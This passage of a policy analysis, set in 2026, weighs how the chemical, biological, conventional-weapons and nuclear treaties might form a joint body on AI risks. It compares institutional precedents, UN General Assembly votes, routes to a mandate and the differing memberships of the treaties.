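The three treaties are still legally separate. At their joint conferences in 2025, the parties to each convention also met on their own for its particular business, and the next round is due in April 2027, according to Council of the EU (2025). The next chemicals treaty, the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury, did not adopt the full model. It has its own secretariat, which plans joint activities with the three treaties' merged secretariat, according to Minamata Convention's *Cooperation and coordination between the secretariats* (2025).

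### What the chemicals treaties had that arms control lacks

The merged secretariats were already all in Geneva under UNEP, which could appoint one person to run them. No official can do the same for the OPCW in The Hague and the IAEA in Vienna. The support units for the BWC and the CCW are the most similar to the merged secretariats, since both are in Geneva and part of UNODA. But these two treaties have little in common on AI, apart from the unlikely case of an autonomous weapon that spreads disease.

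The chemicals process also had financial support from Switzerland, which hosted the secretariats. Boljkovac and colleagues credit it with paying for studies, extraordinary meetings and trial arrangements, and they think the promise not to raise costs was essential to keeping hesitant governments on board. A joint group on AI could not offer comparable savings, because the four treaties have few duplicate offices to merge. Its work would be new, so it would add to the bills of organisations that already struggle to collect what members owe them.

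The subject was easier too. The 45 members mostly discussed who should share legal, web or accounting services, and nobody had to reveal a military capability or accept a limit on one. The consensus rule alone does not explain the difference, because the Bali package also passed without objection, and governments could accept one another's demands there because the stakes were low.

Another advantage, which gets little attention, is that the United States has never been a party to any of the three conventions. Its delegates in Bali could argue about costs but could not block the decision. The United States and Russia are both parties to all four arms-control treaties, and either could withhold consent under the BWC, the CCW and the NPT.

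Some parts of the method would still transfer. Giving each treaty the same number of seats would keep the NPT's nuclear issues from dominating. Matching decisions under each treaty would leave its parties in charge, and a trial period with a fixed review would let doubtful governments agree to something they could later end. The order of events in the chemicals case also matters, because the parties asked for studies before creating the group. The OPCW has done a study on AI, but there has been none under the other three treaties.

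### The Rio liaison group and the 1540 Committee

Two other bodies connect several treaties or weapon types at the UN level, and neither required a merger.

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced three conventions, on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. Since 2001 they have had a Joint Liaison Group, which consists of the heads of the secretariats, other staff and officers of the scientific advisory bodies. It exchanges information and looks for activities that would serve more than one convention. Governments have no seats in it, so it counts as cooperation between secretariats.

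The liaison group has lasted for a quarter of a century, probably because it requires so little of anyone. Its limits show when the treaties' goals conflict. A project that plants fast-growing trees to absorb carbon may destroy a natural grassland and its wildlife. The biodiversity staff can raise this with the climate staff, but only the parties to the climate convention can change the rules that reward such projects. Membership is also a complication, because the United States never joined the biodiversity convention. A liaison group for the arms-control treaties would be cheap but would have the same limits.

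At the other extreme, the 1540 Committee is made up of the 15 governments on the Security Council. It monitors how countries carry out resolution 1540, the 2004 order to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Currently, up to nine experts help it compare each country's laws with the resolution's requirements, using a standard table. More than 180 governments have reported to it at least once. The committee also passes requests for help, such as training for customs officers, to governments and organisations that can provide it. Its current mandate runs until November 2032.

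The committee is the nearest thing to an existing joint group, because no other committee of governments at the UN works continuously on these three kinds of weapon under one mandate. The Council avoided conflict with the treaties by stating that nothing in the resolution changes the rights and duties of their parties or the responsibilities of the OPCW and the IAEA. The resolution covers technology as well as materials, at least where treaties or national control lists include it. The committee could therefore ask governments, without a new resolution, whether their laws cover an AI model that helps someone make a nerve agent. Adding this question to its standard table would produce the first worldwide comparison of such laws and provide some of the missing information about general-purpose models and cloud laboratories.

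The committee has weaknesses for this purpose. It has no inspectors, and it imposes no penalties on governments that ignore it. It decides by consensus, so any of its 15 members, not just the five permanent ones, can block a decision. Governments that resented the Council's writing laws for everyone in 2004 would resent an expansion into software even more. The resolution does not cover what armed forces do with their own weapons, which excludes autonomous weapons, targeting software and nuclear command.

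### The proposal for an open-ended working group on military AI

The only live proposal for a new UN group of governments in this field concerns the military use of AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided, by 167 votes to 5, to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Netherlands introduced the text with 63 co-sponsors and told the First Committee that the text presumed no fixed endpoint, according to a UN transcript. Governments were to discuss the Secretary-General's report on military AI, proposals for new norms and possible next steps. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs said that international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies could take part in full, and that it had to send the First Committee a factual summary.

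The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), experts described systems already in use, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran between February and April. Many participants worried that faster targeting leaves less time for human judgement and so makes unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Some also raised nuclear command systems. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed on none of these, but they largely agreed that more consultations would help. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly.

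Much of the meeting was about procedure. According to Just Security, many governments favoured an OEWG, but several warned that it would need a careful mandate focused on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures (steps that reduce suspicion, like notifying each other of tests) or the design of responsible systems. The UN has used this kind of group for cyber security and outer space. Writing for GCSP, Cleobury thought these were useful examples because they sought common understandings about how states behave and did not try to regulate the technology itself. As an alternative, Russia suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which decides by consensus and normally meets for only three weeks a year.

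The sponsors had a timing problem because many governments wanted to know what the CCW would do about autonomous weapons before they committed to another group. The CCW's parties have since extended their talks until 2028, so governments no longer have to wait for that decision. The two groups' subjects would still overlap, since an autonomous weapon is also a military use of AI. A sensible mandate for the OEWG would cover software that advises commanders and leave the weapons the GGE is discussing to the GGE. Delegates would spend some time arguing about where to draw the line, because the same system can often either advise a commander or operate a weapon autonomously, depending on its settings.

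The General Assembly could create an OEWG by a vote, without asking the parties to any treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan could join as full members even though they are outside the NPT, so the OEWG could discuss nuclear command with all the nuclear-armed states, if they attended. Its recommendations would go to the Assembly, and the treaties' parties could ignore them. It would also start from what armed forces do, whereas a joint group of the four treaties would start from the weapons those treaties cover, whoever makes them.

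An OEWG would give governments a place to begin discussing the missing rules on targeting software and nuclear command, while a joint group would be more useful where the OPCW and BWC processes mainly need to share facts and contacts.

### Summits outside the UN

The Netherlands also began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Governments, companies and researchers met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to SIPRI, the organisers had postponed the A Coruña summit from September 2025. Kenya announced at the June exchanges that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The organisers have not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

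REAIM has already addressed some of the issues that a joint group would. About 60 governments endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from its Seoul summit, a voluntary text on AI that covers chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons. They agreed on the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. Governments drafted the text without having to satisfy Russia, and China chose not to endorse it.

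Summits can move quickly and include the companies that build the technology, but the governments that most need persuading may be absent, and nobody checks what happens afterwards. A Just Security article argued that the Nairobi summit could be worthwhile if it gave African and other developing countries better access to those companies. A session there on chemical and biological misuse would also give treaty officials a cheap way to meet developers, and it would need no mandate.

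| Body | Who takes part | Source of authority | Subject | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals working group (2007–08) | 15 representatives from each of three treaties | Matching decisions by three conferences | Administration and practical cooperation | Recommend one text to all three conferences |
| Rio liaison group (since 2001) | Treaty staff and officers of scientific bodies | Cooperation between secretariats | Climate, biodiversity, desertification | Share information and plan joint activities |
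| 1540 Committee (since 2004) | The 15 members of the Security Council | Binding Council resolution | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in private hands | Review national laws and arrange help |
| OEWG on military AI (proposed) | Any UN member state | General Assembly resolution | Armed forces' use of AI | Recommend measures to the Assembly |
| REAIM summits (since 2023) | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Host governments | Military AI | Publish voluntary commitments |
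| Joint group of the four treaties (hypothetical) | Governments that each treaty's parties choose | Separate decisions under each treaty | AI problems common to two or more treaties | Recommend one text to each treaty's parties |

### Whether treaties do better joined or apart

Political scientists call a set of overlapping agreements with nobody in overall charge a "regime complex", and they disagree about whether this arrangement is a defect. The best-known case in its favour is Robert Keohane and David Victor's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), which argues that loosely linked institutions can be more flexible across subjects and adapt better over time than one comprehensive regime, especially where governments are unsure of the science and of their own interests. Each institution can try something different, and a failure in one need not stop the others.

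AI fits their description well. The OPCW could finish its study without waiting for the BWC's parties to design a scientific body. If the parties to both treaties had needed to agree on a joint study first, there might still be no study. The counterargument is that chemists and biologists would then have missed the same problem together. But the OPCW published its results, so biologists can read them.

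Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful governments benefit from keeping international law in many small pieces. Weaker states find it hard to build alliances across narrow forums or to trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and a powerful state that dislikes one forum can move to another. The debate over autonomous weapons gives this some support. Just Security observed that many major military powers want to keep the subject in the CCW, where each of them can block an outcome, and out of the General Assembly. A joint group might make it harder for these governments to choose among forums, but only if its rules did not give them a veto.

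In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (2009), Frank Biermann and colleagues found that fragmentation does most harm when institutions have conflicting principles and rival members, and much less when one core institution holds the others together. The four arms-control treaties have no core institution, but they seldom contradict one another. Most of their gaps exist because the treaties don't address a subject, such as nuclear command, or because enforcement is weak, as with the BWC. This weakens the case for merging them, since a merger mainly helps when rules clash.

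Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the arguments for and against a central body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). Such a body can save small countries from attending too many meetings and make it harder for governments to take an issue to whichever forum favours them. But it can take years to build and then prove too rigid for a fast-moving technology. The three concluded that much depends on the design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. The initial design matters because joint groups tend to keep the powers and voting rules they start with.

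Diplomats worry most about deadlock. Negotiators often link subjects so that each side gets something it wants, as they did in the Bali package. But linking can just as easily let each side block progress on one subject until it gets its way on another. Linking the BWC's cooperation and science mechanisms has delayed both for four years. In 2015 the NPT's parties failed to adopt a final document, largely because they could not agree on a conference about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and so they also lost the language they had agreed on other matters.

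Two cases from 2026 involved AI directly. Many governments wanted the UN Disarmament Commission to draft recommendations on new technologies. The United States opposed putting the subject on the agenda, and the full commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. At the CCW conference in November, Russian objections over procedure led the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties never held their usual review of the convention, including its rules on mines and incendiary weapons, which are unrelated to the dispute over autonomous weapons.

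In all these cases the subjects shared one agenda and one consensus rule. The chemicals treaties avoided the problem because their joint group only gave advice and each treaty's conference made its own decisions. When the Stockholm parties could not agree on a compliance mechanism, the Rotterdam parties could still go ahead with theirs. A joint group on AI would carry a similarly low risk if its recommendations took effect under each treaty once that treaty's parties adopted them. The risk would be much higher if none could take effect until the parties to all four treaties had agreed.

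A badly designed link could harm the CWC most, because its parties can outvote a government that objects, as they did over Syria. If they referred AI questions to a joint group that worked by consensus, and then waited for its report, they would give that government a veto it does not have under the CWC. Keeping the treaties separate would not entirely remove this danger. The sponsors of the military AI resolution had no formal tie to the CCW, but many of the governments whose support they needed still chose to wait for the CCW's conference before committing to a new group.

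## Obtaining a mandate

Any joint group needs a mandate from someone with the authority to create it. The parties to the four treaties could adopt matching decisions, as the chemicals conferences did. The General Assembly or the Security Council could pass a resolution. The UN Disarmament Commission could recommend a group, and the Secretary-General could set one up among UN staff.

| Route | How the decision passes | Who can block it | Effect on the treaty bodies |
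|---|---|---|---|
| Matching decisions under all four treaties | CWC: two-thirds vote if consensus fails. BWC, CCW and NPT: consensus | Any party to the BWC, the CCW or the NPT | Binding on each treaty's own meetings and staff |
| General Assembly resolution | Majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions | No single government | Invitation only; UN staff must carry it out |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members | Can bind UN member states; requests to the OPCW and the IAEA |
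| UN Disarmament Commission | Consensus in practice | Any UN member state | Recommendation to the General Assembly |
| Secretary-General's own decision | No vote | Nobody formally, though governments control the budget | Instruction to UN staff, invitation to everyone else |

### Matching decisions under four treaties

Matching decisions by the parties to each treaty would give a joint group the strongest standing, because the parties would have told their own officials to take part and agreed to receive the results. Such decisions would also be the hardest to get. According to the United Nations, five countries voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in December 2025: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Burundi, Russia and the United States are parties to all four treaties. North Korea belongs to the BWC and Israel to the CCW, and neither has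 joined the CWC.

Consensus would therefore let four of the five opponents object under the BWC, four under the CCW, and three under the NPT (four if North Korea never validly left it). The other parties could outvote them only under the CWC. These counts are a rough guide, since a government can dislike a resolution on military AI and still accept a group on chemical and biological misuse. The United States did help pay for the OPCW's study. But under a consensus rule, a party can also object for reasons unrelated to AI.

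The treaties' meeting schedules are a further obstacle. CWC parties meet every year and BWC parties will hold their review by the end of 2027, but the next NPT review conference would normally fall in 2031. The chemicals conferences took less than a year to agree to their working group. Agreement across the four arms-control treaties could easily take five years, even if nobody objected.

The IAEA's Board of Governors could authorise the agency's staff to join a group without any decision under the NPT, whose parties cannot instruct the IAEA. The board consists of 35 governments and decides most questions by majority. The OPCW and the IAEA are therefore the only two of the organisations concerned whose governments could outvote an objector. A group of only those two would have a secure mandate, but it would leave out biology, which has more AI problems in common with chemistry than nuclear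 inspection does.

### The Disarmament Commission

The Disarmament Commission makes recommendations to the General Assembly. The Assembly set it up in its present form in 1978 and asked it to make every effort to decide substantive matters by consensus. That wording would allow a vote as a last resort, but governments treat consensus as the rule. Since 1999 they have agreed on recommendations only twice, on conventional arms in 2017 and on outer space in 2023.

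A single government can stop formal work from starting. In 2026 the United States objected to an item on new technologies, which left the members without the agreed agenda they needed to begin.

That objection had a precedent in late 2025, when the United States asked for a vote on the Assembly's annual resolution about the commission's report. The plenary passed the resolution by 172 to 1 with one abstention, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. A majority of that size can instruct the UN's staff to prepare a meeting, but it could not get the commission to adopt an agenda.

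Russia still proposed holding talks on military AI in the commission, presumably because it would have a veto there. The United States would have one too, and had shown that it was willing to use it. A joint group that depended on the commission would need both countries' agreement, and even then the commission would only make a recommendation, which the Assembly would still have to act on.

### The Security Council

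A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. The Council can bind UN member states, as it did in resolution 1540, but not the OPCW or the IAEA, which are not UN members. But Article 48 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. The Council could therefore oblige governments to use their positions in the OPCW and the IAEA to support a joint group, which no other UN body could do.

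The permanent members of the Security Council are far from agreeing on a mandate. At a Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China called for limits and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. Russia's ambassador has said Russia sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

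In theory, the Security Council could create a committee on AI and weapons over a permanent member's objection. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, and the Charter lists the Council's power to create subsidiary bodies under the heading "Procedure". In 1959 the Council used this argument to send a subcommittee to Laos against the Soviet Union's vote. A majority could try the same today, but the overruled government would dispute the committee's legality from the start and would have no reason to supply it with anything.

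### What the General Assembly has voted for

Disarmament texts go through two votes, one in the First Committee in October or November and one in the full Assembly, called the plenary, normally in December. A simple majority is enough in committee, but in plenary the Charter requires two thirds for recommendations on international peace and security. Abstentions do not count towards either total. Each result in the table gives the votes for, against and abstaining.

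| Subject (2025 resolution) | Committee, autumn 2025 | Plenary, December 2025 | Committee, autumn 2026 | New process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (80/58) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | 171 in favour | Three days of exchanges in 2026, then a "structured dialogue" |
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 163–5–9 | None; calls for negotiations |
| AI in nuclear command and control (80/23) | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | No count available | None |

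The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports 166 votes in favour of the committee's text on military AI, but Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* also gives 163.

All three resolutions comfortably cleared the two-thirds threshold. The one on nuclear command had the narrowest support, but 118 of the 127 governments that voted yes or no still backed it, or 93 per cent. If all 44 abstaining governments had voted against it, the share would have been 69 per cent, just enough to pass. However, six of the nine nuclear-armed countries, the governments that matter most, voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

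Only the military AI text has created anything new. Its 2025 version set up the June exchanges in Geneva. The plenary voted separately on the paragraph creating them and passed it by 149 to 3, with 5 abstentions, so at least two of the five governments that voted against the whole resolution did not vote against the exchanges.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third annual version of the resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports South Korea's announcement that 171 of the UN's 193 members voted in favour, eight more than the committee's figure a year earlier. A dialogue is less than the open-ended working group that many governments had favoured in June, and the name does not settle who will chair it, how often it will meet or whether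 it will produce recommendations. But governments expect it to continue, which makes it more than three days of talks with no promised follow-up.

The resolution on autonomous weapons went in the other direction. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their list of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 governments called for negotiations on rules. Five voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The nine abstentions included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, Thanh Niên's *LHQ tranh luận về 'rô bốt sát thủ'* reported. Three weeks later the CCW's parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. The case shows that even a large Assembly majority cannot bind a treaty process that works by consensus.

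The Assembly sent the subject of nuclear command back to existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties. The resolution's third paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), stresses the need to develop common understandings within their "respective mandates". For the NPT, that meant a conference whose parties reached no agreement in May 2026.

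None of these texts mentions a joint group, but the Assembly recently showed that it could create one made up of experts. In December 2025 it voted 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to establish a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The Secretary-General will choose 21 experts from governments' nominations to serve in a personal capacity. They will hold four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029. They should seek consensus, but any expert who disagrees may add a separate view to the report, so nobody can suppress a finding. UNODA will support the group, and the Assembly invited UNIDIR to give technical help.

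Most of that design would suit a group on AI and the weapons treaties. The Assembly could ask the OPCW and the IAEA to nominate people and invite the parties to the treaties to consider the group's report.

Sponsors would also have to choose which resolution should carry the request. The Assembly passes a resolution on the CWC every year, but governments use it to argue over who used chemical weapons and where. In 2025 they voted separately on 13 of its paragraphs, one of which passed the plenary with only 81 votes in favour and 54 abstentions. The resolutions on the BWC and the CCW passed without a vote. So did India's annual resolution on the role of science and technology in international security and disarmament, which covers the relevant subject and is not tied to any treaty's disputes. Adding a new body to India's resolution would probably end that agreement, since France, the United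 Kingdom, the United States and Iran all recorded reservations or explanations even though the text did not propose one.

### Why governments vote as they do

The United States supported the military AI resolution in 2024, when the First Committee passed it by 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, according to the UN. In 2025, under President Trump, it voted against that year's text, saying it risked leading to a regime of "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American warfighters. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP (2026) reported.

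These are objections to the UN governing a technology. The United States has been much more accepting of AI work inside a weapons treaty, both at the OPCW and in Trump's plan for software to verify the BWC. A sponsor who wanted American consent would therefore do better to propose a group on chemical and biological weapons, with AI as one of its topics, than an AI group that also covers weapons. Both proposals might produce the same group, and some diplomats would find the distinction silly, but the American votes suggest that it matters.

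Russia's argument is about which forum should handle these issues. When the First Committee passed its original resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, the Russian delegate said the text was meant to undermine the CCW's group of governmental experts (UN, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Russia also opposed the military AI texts, and at the exchanges in June 2026 it insisted that any new process work by consensus.

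Russian diplomats have been less attached to consensus when they had enough votes to win. In November 2026 Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, proposed a resolution on civilian AI in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. It passed by 79 to 57, with China, India and Brazil in favour. CNews reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gave 47. Russia and the Western governments each made the argument the other had made in the First Committee. The British delegate complained that the text lacked consensus, and Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed its substance. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to postpone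 important decisions.

The close vote should worry anyone designing a joint group, because the text explicitly excluded military uses. Governments divided much more sharply over civilian AI than they had over military AI, partly because of the sponsor and partly for fear of interfering with existing bodies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. A joint group that studied commercial AI models would face the same concern.

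China's position is between those of the other two. It abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and usually argues that the CCW is the right place to address them. It neither opposed nor abstained on military AI in December 2025. It voted for the scientific panel and told the Security Council that it wanted limits. China would probably accept an Assembly group on AI and weapons so long as the group did not affect Chinese forces. China's hosting of an OPCW meeting in Shanghai also suggests this.

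The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored the military AI resolution since 2024 and have asked for a little more each time: a report in the first year, a short meeting in the second and a dialogue in the third. This approach has lost them American support but few other votes. They have not yet asked any country to accept a rule, which would be harder. Austria, which leads the resolution on autonomous weapons, wants binding rules sooner. It has used the Assembly to put pressure on the CCW, where it was one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November. The Netherlands and South Korea would be natural sponsors for a group that shares information, and Austria for one meant to write law.

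The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, could decide any Assembly vote by itself. In November 2025 Cuba told the First Committee that the movement's 2024 summit in Kampala had shown that it could coordinate positions, according to a United Nations transcript. The movement has coordinated only loosely on military AI. Most members voted in favour in December 2025, but Burundi and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. India, which voted against the autonomous weapons text in 2023, neither opposed it nor abstained in December 2025.

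Many of these governments want access to the technology and a say in the rules. Cuba supported Russia's text on civilian AI on those grounds. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue. A resolution on a joint group might still pass if it promised neither, but with a smaller majority and many abstentions.

### Consensus or a majority

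Majority voting produces decisions, but the major powers may ignore them, whereas consensus keeps those powers involved. Experience with earlier UN processes supports both points, with some complications.

In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, Russia never has, and the United States signed but did not ratify. The majority vote achieved a fair amount, since it produced a treaty that China eventually joined and that exporters in many other countries now have to apply.

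The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging case. The Assembly voted to convene the negotiations, and participants adopted the treaty in 2017 by 122 to 1, but no nuclear-armed country took part. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in early December 2026, 75 countries called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so agreement among the 75 need not change how any of the nine uses software in nuclear command.

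A majority can also create a group that must decide by consensus. The Assembly did this in 2021 with a working group on threats to satellites. Russia's objections kept the group from agreeing on a final report in 2023, so two years' work produced only discussions. In 2018 the Assembly created two rival cyber security bodies in the same session, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States, because each side could find a majority. Governments took several years to merge the work, but by 2025 the Assembly could adopt its resolution on the successor group without a vote, which suggests that the split did no lasting harm.

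For a joint group on AI, the balance depends on what the group needs from the objectors. A group discussing targeting software or nuclear command needs the armed forces that run these systems, so there is little point in outvoting their governments. A group assessing whether chatbots help people make toxins needs scientists and companies. Independent experts can serve on a body that their government rejects, at least in countries that let them. The scientific panel on AI, for example, has two American members, the professors Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, although the United States voted against it.

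This argument is weaker for the AI companies. Most of the leading developers are American, and they may be reluctant to give evidence to a body that the US government has denounced. They have cooperated with other outside evaluators while Washington opposed global rules, so they may cooperate with the group too. If they didn't, the group would have to rely on published research and on models that anyone can download.

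On the evidence, an Assembly resolution adopted by majority, with the verification experts' rule on dissenting views, would be the best way to create an expert group. It would work poorly for a group of governments, because the military powers would probably leave under majority voting, and under consensus Russia or the United States could hold up the group as they have held up the CCW and the Disarmament Commission.

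### Whether talks between Washington and Beijing change the prospects

The United States and China have discussed AI with each other more than their speeches in New York suggest. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

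The United States and China have not changed their votes so far. In October, after the dialogue was announced, the United States again voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons and China again abstained. In November the American delegation at the CCW conference was still asking for a five-year process without binding rules. Governments will say things to each other that they will not accept as demands from the Assembly. The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in 2024 on nuclear decisions, for example, did not lead to American support for the Assembly's resolution on the subject, though a change of president partly explains this.

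The United States and China have cooperated on AI at the UN before. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text. Neither resolution covered military uses. If the two governments wanted a joint group on chemical and biological misuse of AI, they could probably get it through the Assembly in a single session, and Russia would find it awkward to oppose them together. Nothing made public about the Shenzhen talks suggests that they discussed such a group. A private channel for incidents may even reduce their interest in one, since it lets them exchange warnings without involving the rest of the UN.

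### What the Secretary-General could start alone

The Secretary-General and the heads of the OPCW and the IAEA could set up a staff group by exchanging letters, without a vote. Governments could not veto the group, but they could block its funding because the Assembly's budget committee normally works by consensus. A small group that met by video and used existing staff would have little funding for them to cut.

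A body that begins this way can get a proper mandate later. In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI on his own authority. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel, and the Assembly agreed to create one in August 2025. The 117 to 2 vote on the panel's members followed in February 2026. The sequence took 28 months, quicker than any plausible set of decisions under the four treaties. The United States had several opportunities to object but could not stop it.

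The same route is open for a joint group, in which staff would meet first and the Assembly would vote on an expert panel once there was some work to show. A new Secretary-General would have to take it, because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). His successor will take office in January with a full agenda, a shortage of money and good reason not to start by quarrelling with Washington over AI.

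## Deciding who takes part and what they may share

Whoever starts the group will also have to decide which countries may join, what part companies and scientists play, and what the members may tell each other. The four treaties have different parties and different rules on secrecy, so the group cannot simply copy one treaty's rules.

### Who belongs to which treaty

The CWC had 193 parties in November 2026, TASS reported. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Signing a treaty without ratifying it obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose, unless the country has made clear that it will not join, but does not commit it to the treaty's detailed rules.

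Official counts of BWC parties are out of date. UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* gives 185, and a United Nations report on 2024 gives 187. The newest figure, 189, comes from a copy of the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The four countries missing from UNODA's list are Comoros, Kiribati, Micronesia and Tuvalu.

The CCW had 128 parties at its review conference. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 67 UN members that are not parties, four of which have signed it. The NPT had 191 parties in 2015, counting North Korea, according to The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*. No country seems to have joined since.

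| UN member | CWC | BWC | CCW | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Signed only | Outside | Party | Outside |
| India, Pakistan | Party | Party | Party | Outside |
| North Korea | Outside | Party | Outside | Disputed |
| Egypt | Outside | Signed only | Signed only | Party |
| South Sudan | Outside | Party | Outside | Outside |
| Chad, Eritrea | Party | Outside | Outside | Party |
| Djibouti | Party | Outside | Party | Party |
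| Haiti, Somalia, Syria | Party | Signed only | Outside | Party |
| Nigeria, Sudan, Viet Nam | Party | Party | Signed only | Party |
| 56 others, including Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Thailand | Party | Party | Outside | Party |

Of the UN's 193 members, 122 belong to all four treaties. Another 59 have joined every treaty except the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A group limited to parties to all four would exclude 29 of Africa's 54 countries, including Kenya, the host of the next summit on military AI.

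| Condition for joining | UN members that qualify | UN members left out | Nuclear-armed states that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to all four treaties | 122 | 71 | 5 of 9 |
| Party to the CWC, BWC and NPT | 181 | 12 | 5 of 9 |
| Party to both the CWC and the BWC | 183 | 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Party to either the CWC or the BWC | 191 | 2 | 8 of 9 |
| Party to at least one of the four | 193 | 0 | 9 of 9 |

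Every UN member belongs to at least one of the treaties, so a group open to parties to any of them would include the whole UN. Its sponsors could still say that every participant had accepted part of the law under discussion. The group could also admit the Holy See and Palestine, which belong to all four treaties, and the Cook Islands and Niue, which belong to the CWC and the BWC.

Membership rules should fit the group's subject. A group on chemical and biological misuse would gain nothing by requiring members to be party to the CCW. Admitting parties to either the CWC or the BWC would exclude only Egypt and Israel.

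A small group would also have to allocate its seats, and the treaties group countries differently. The OPCW has five regional groups. According to UNODA, the BWC's parties use three, with China in the non-aligned group. In 2022 Russia left the BWC's Eastern European group and formed a "Group of One". If each BWC group received the same number of seats, Russia would have as many as all the Western countries together. It would be simpler to give the sponsors a fixed number of seats and ask them to spread those seats reasonably across regions.

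### Countries that have not accepted a treaty

Israel has never accepted OPCW inspections. As a full member of a joint group that proposed new ways for inspectors to use AI, it would help write rules that it does not have to follow or pay for, and CWC parties could reasonably object. Some would also object, less convincingly, that a seat rewards countries for staying out of the CWC. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel remains outside the NPT, and a place in a working group on software is unlikely to change that.

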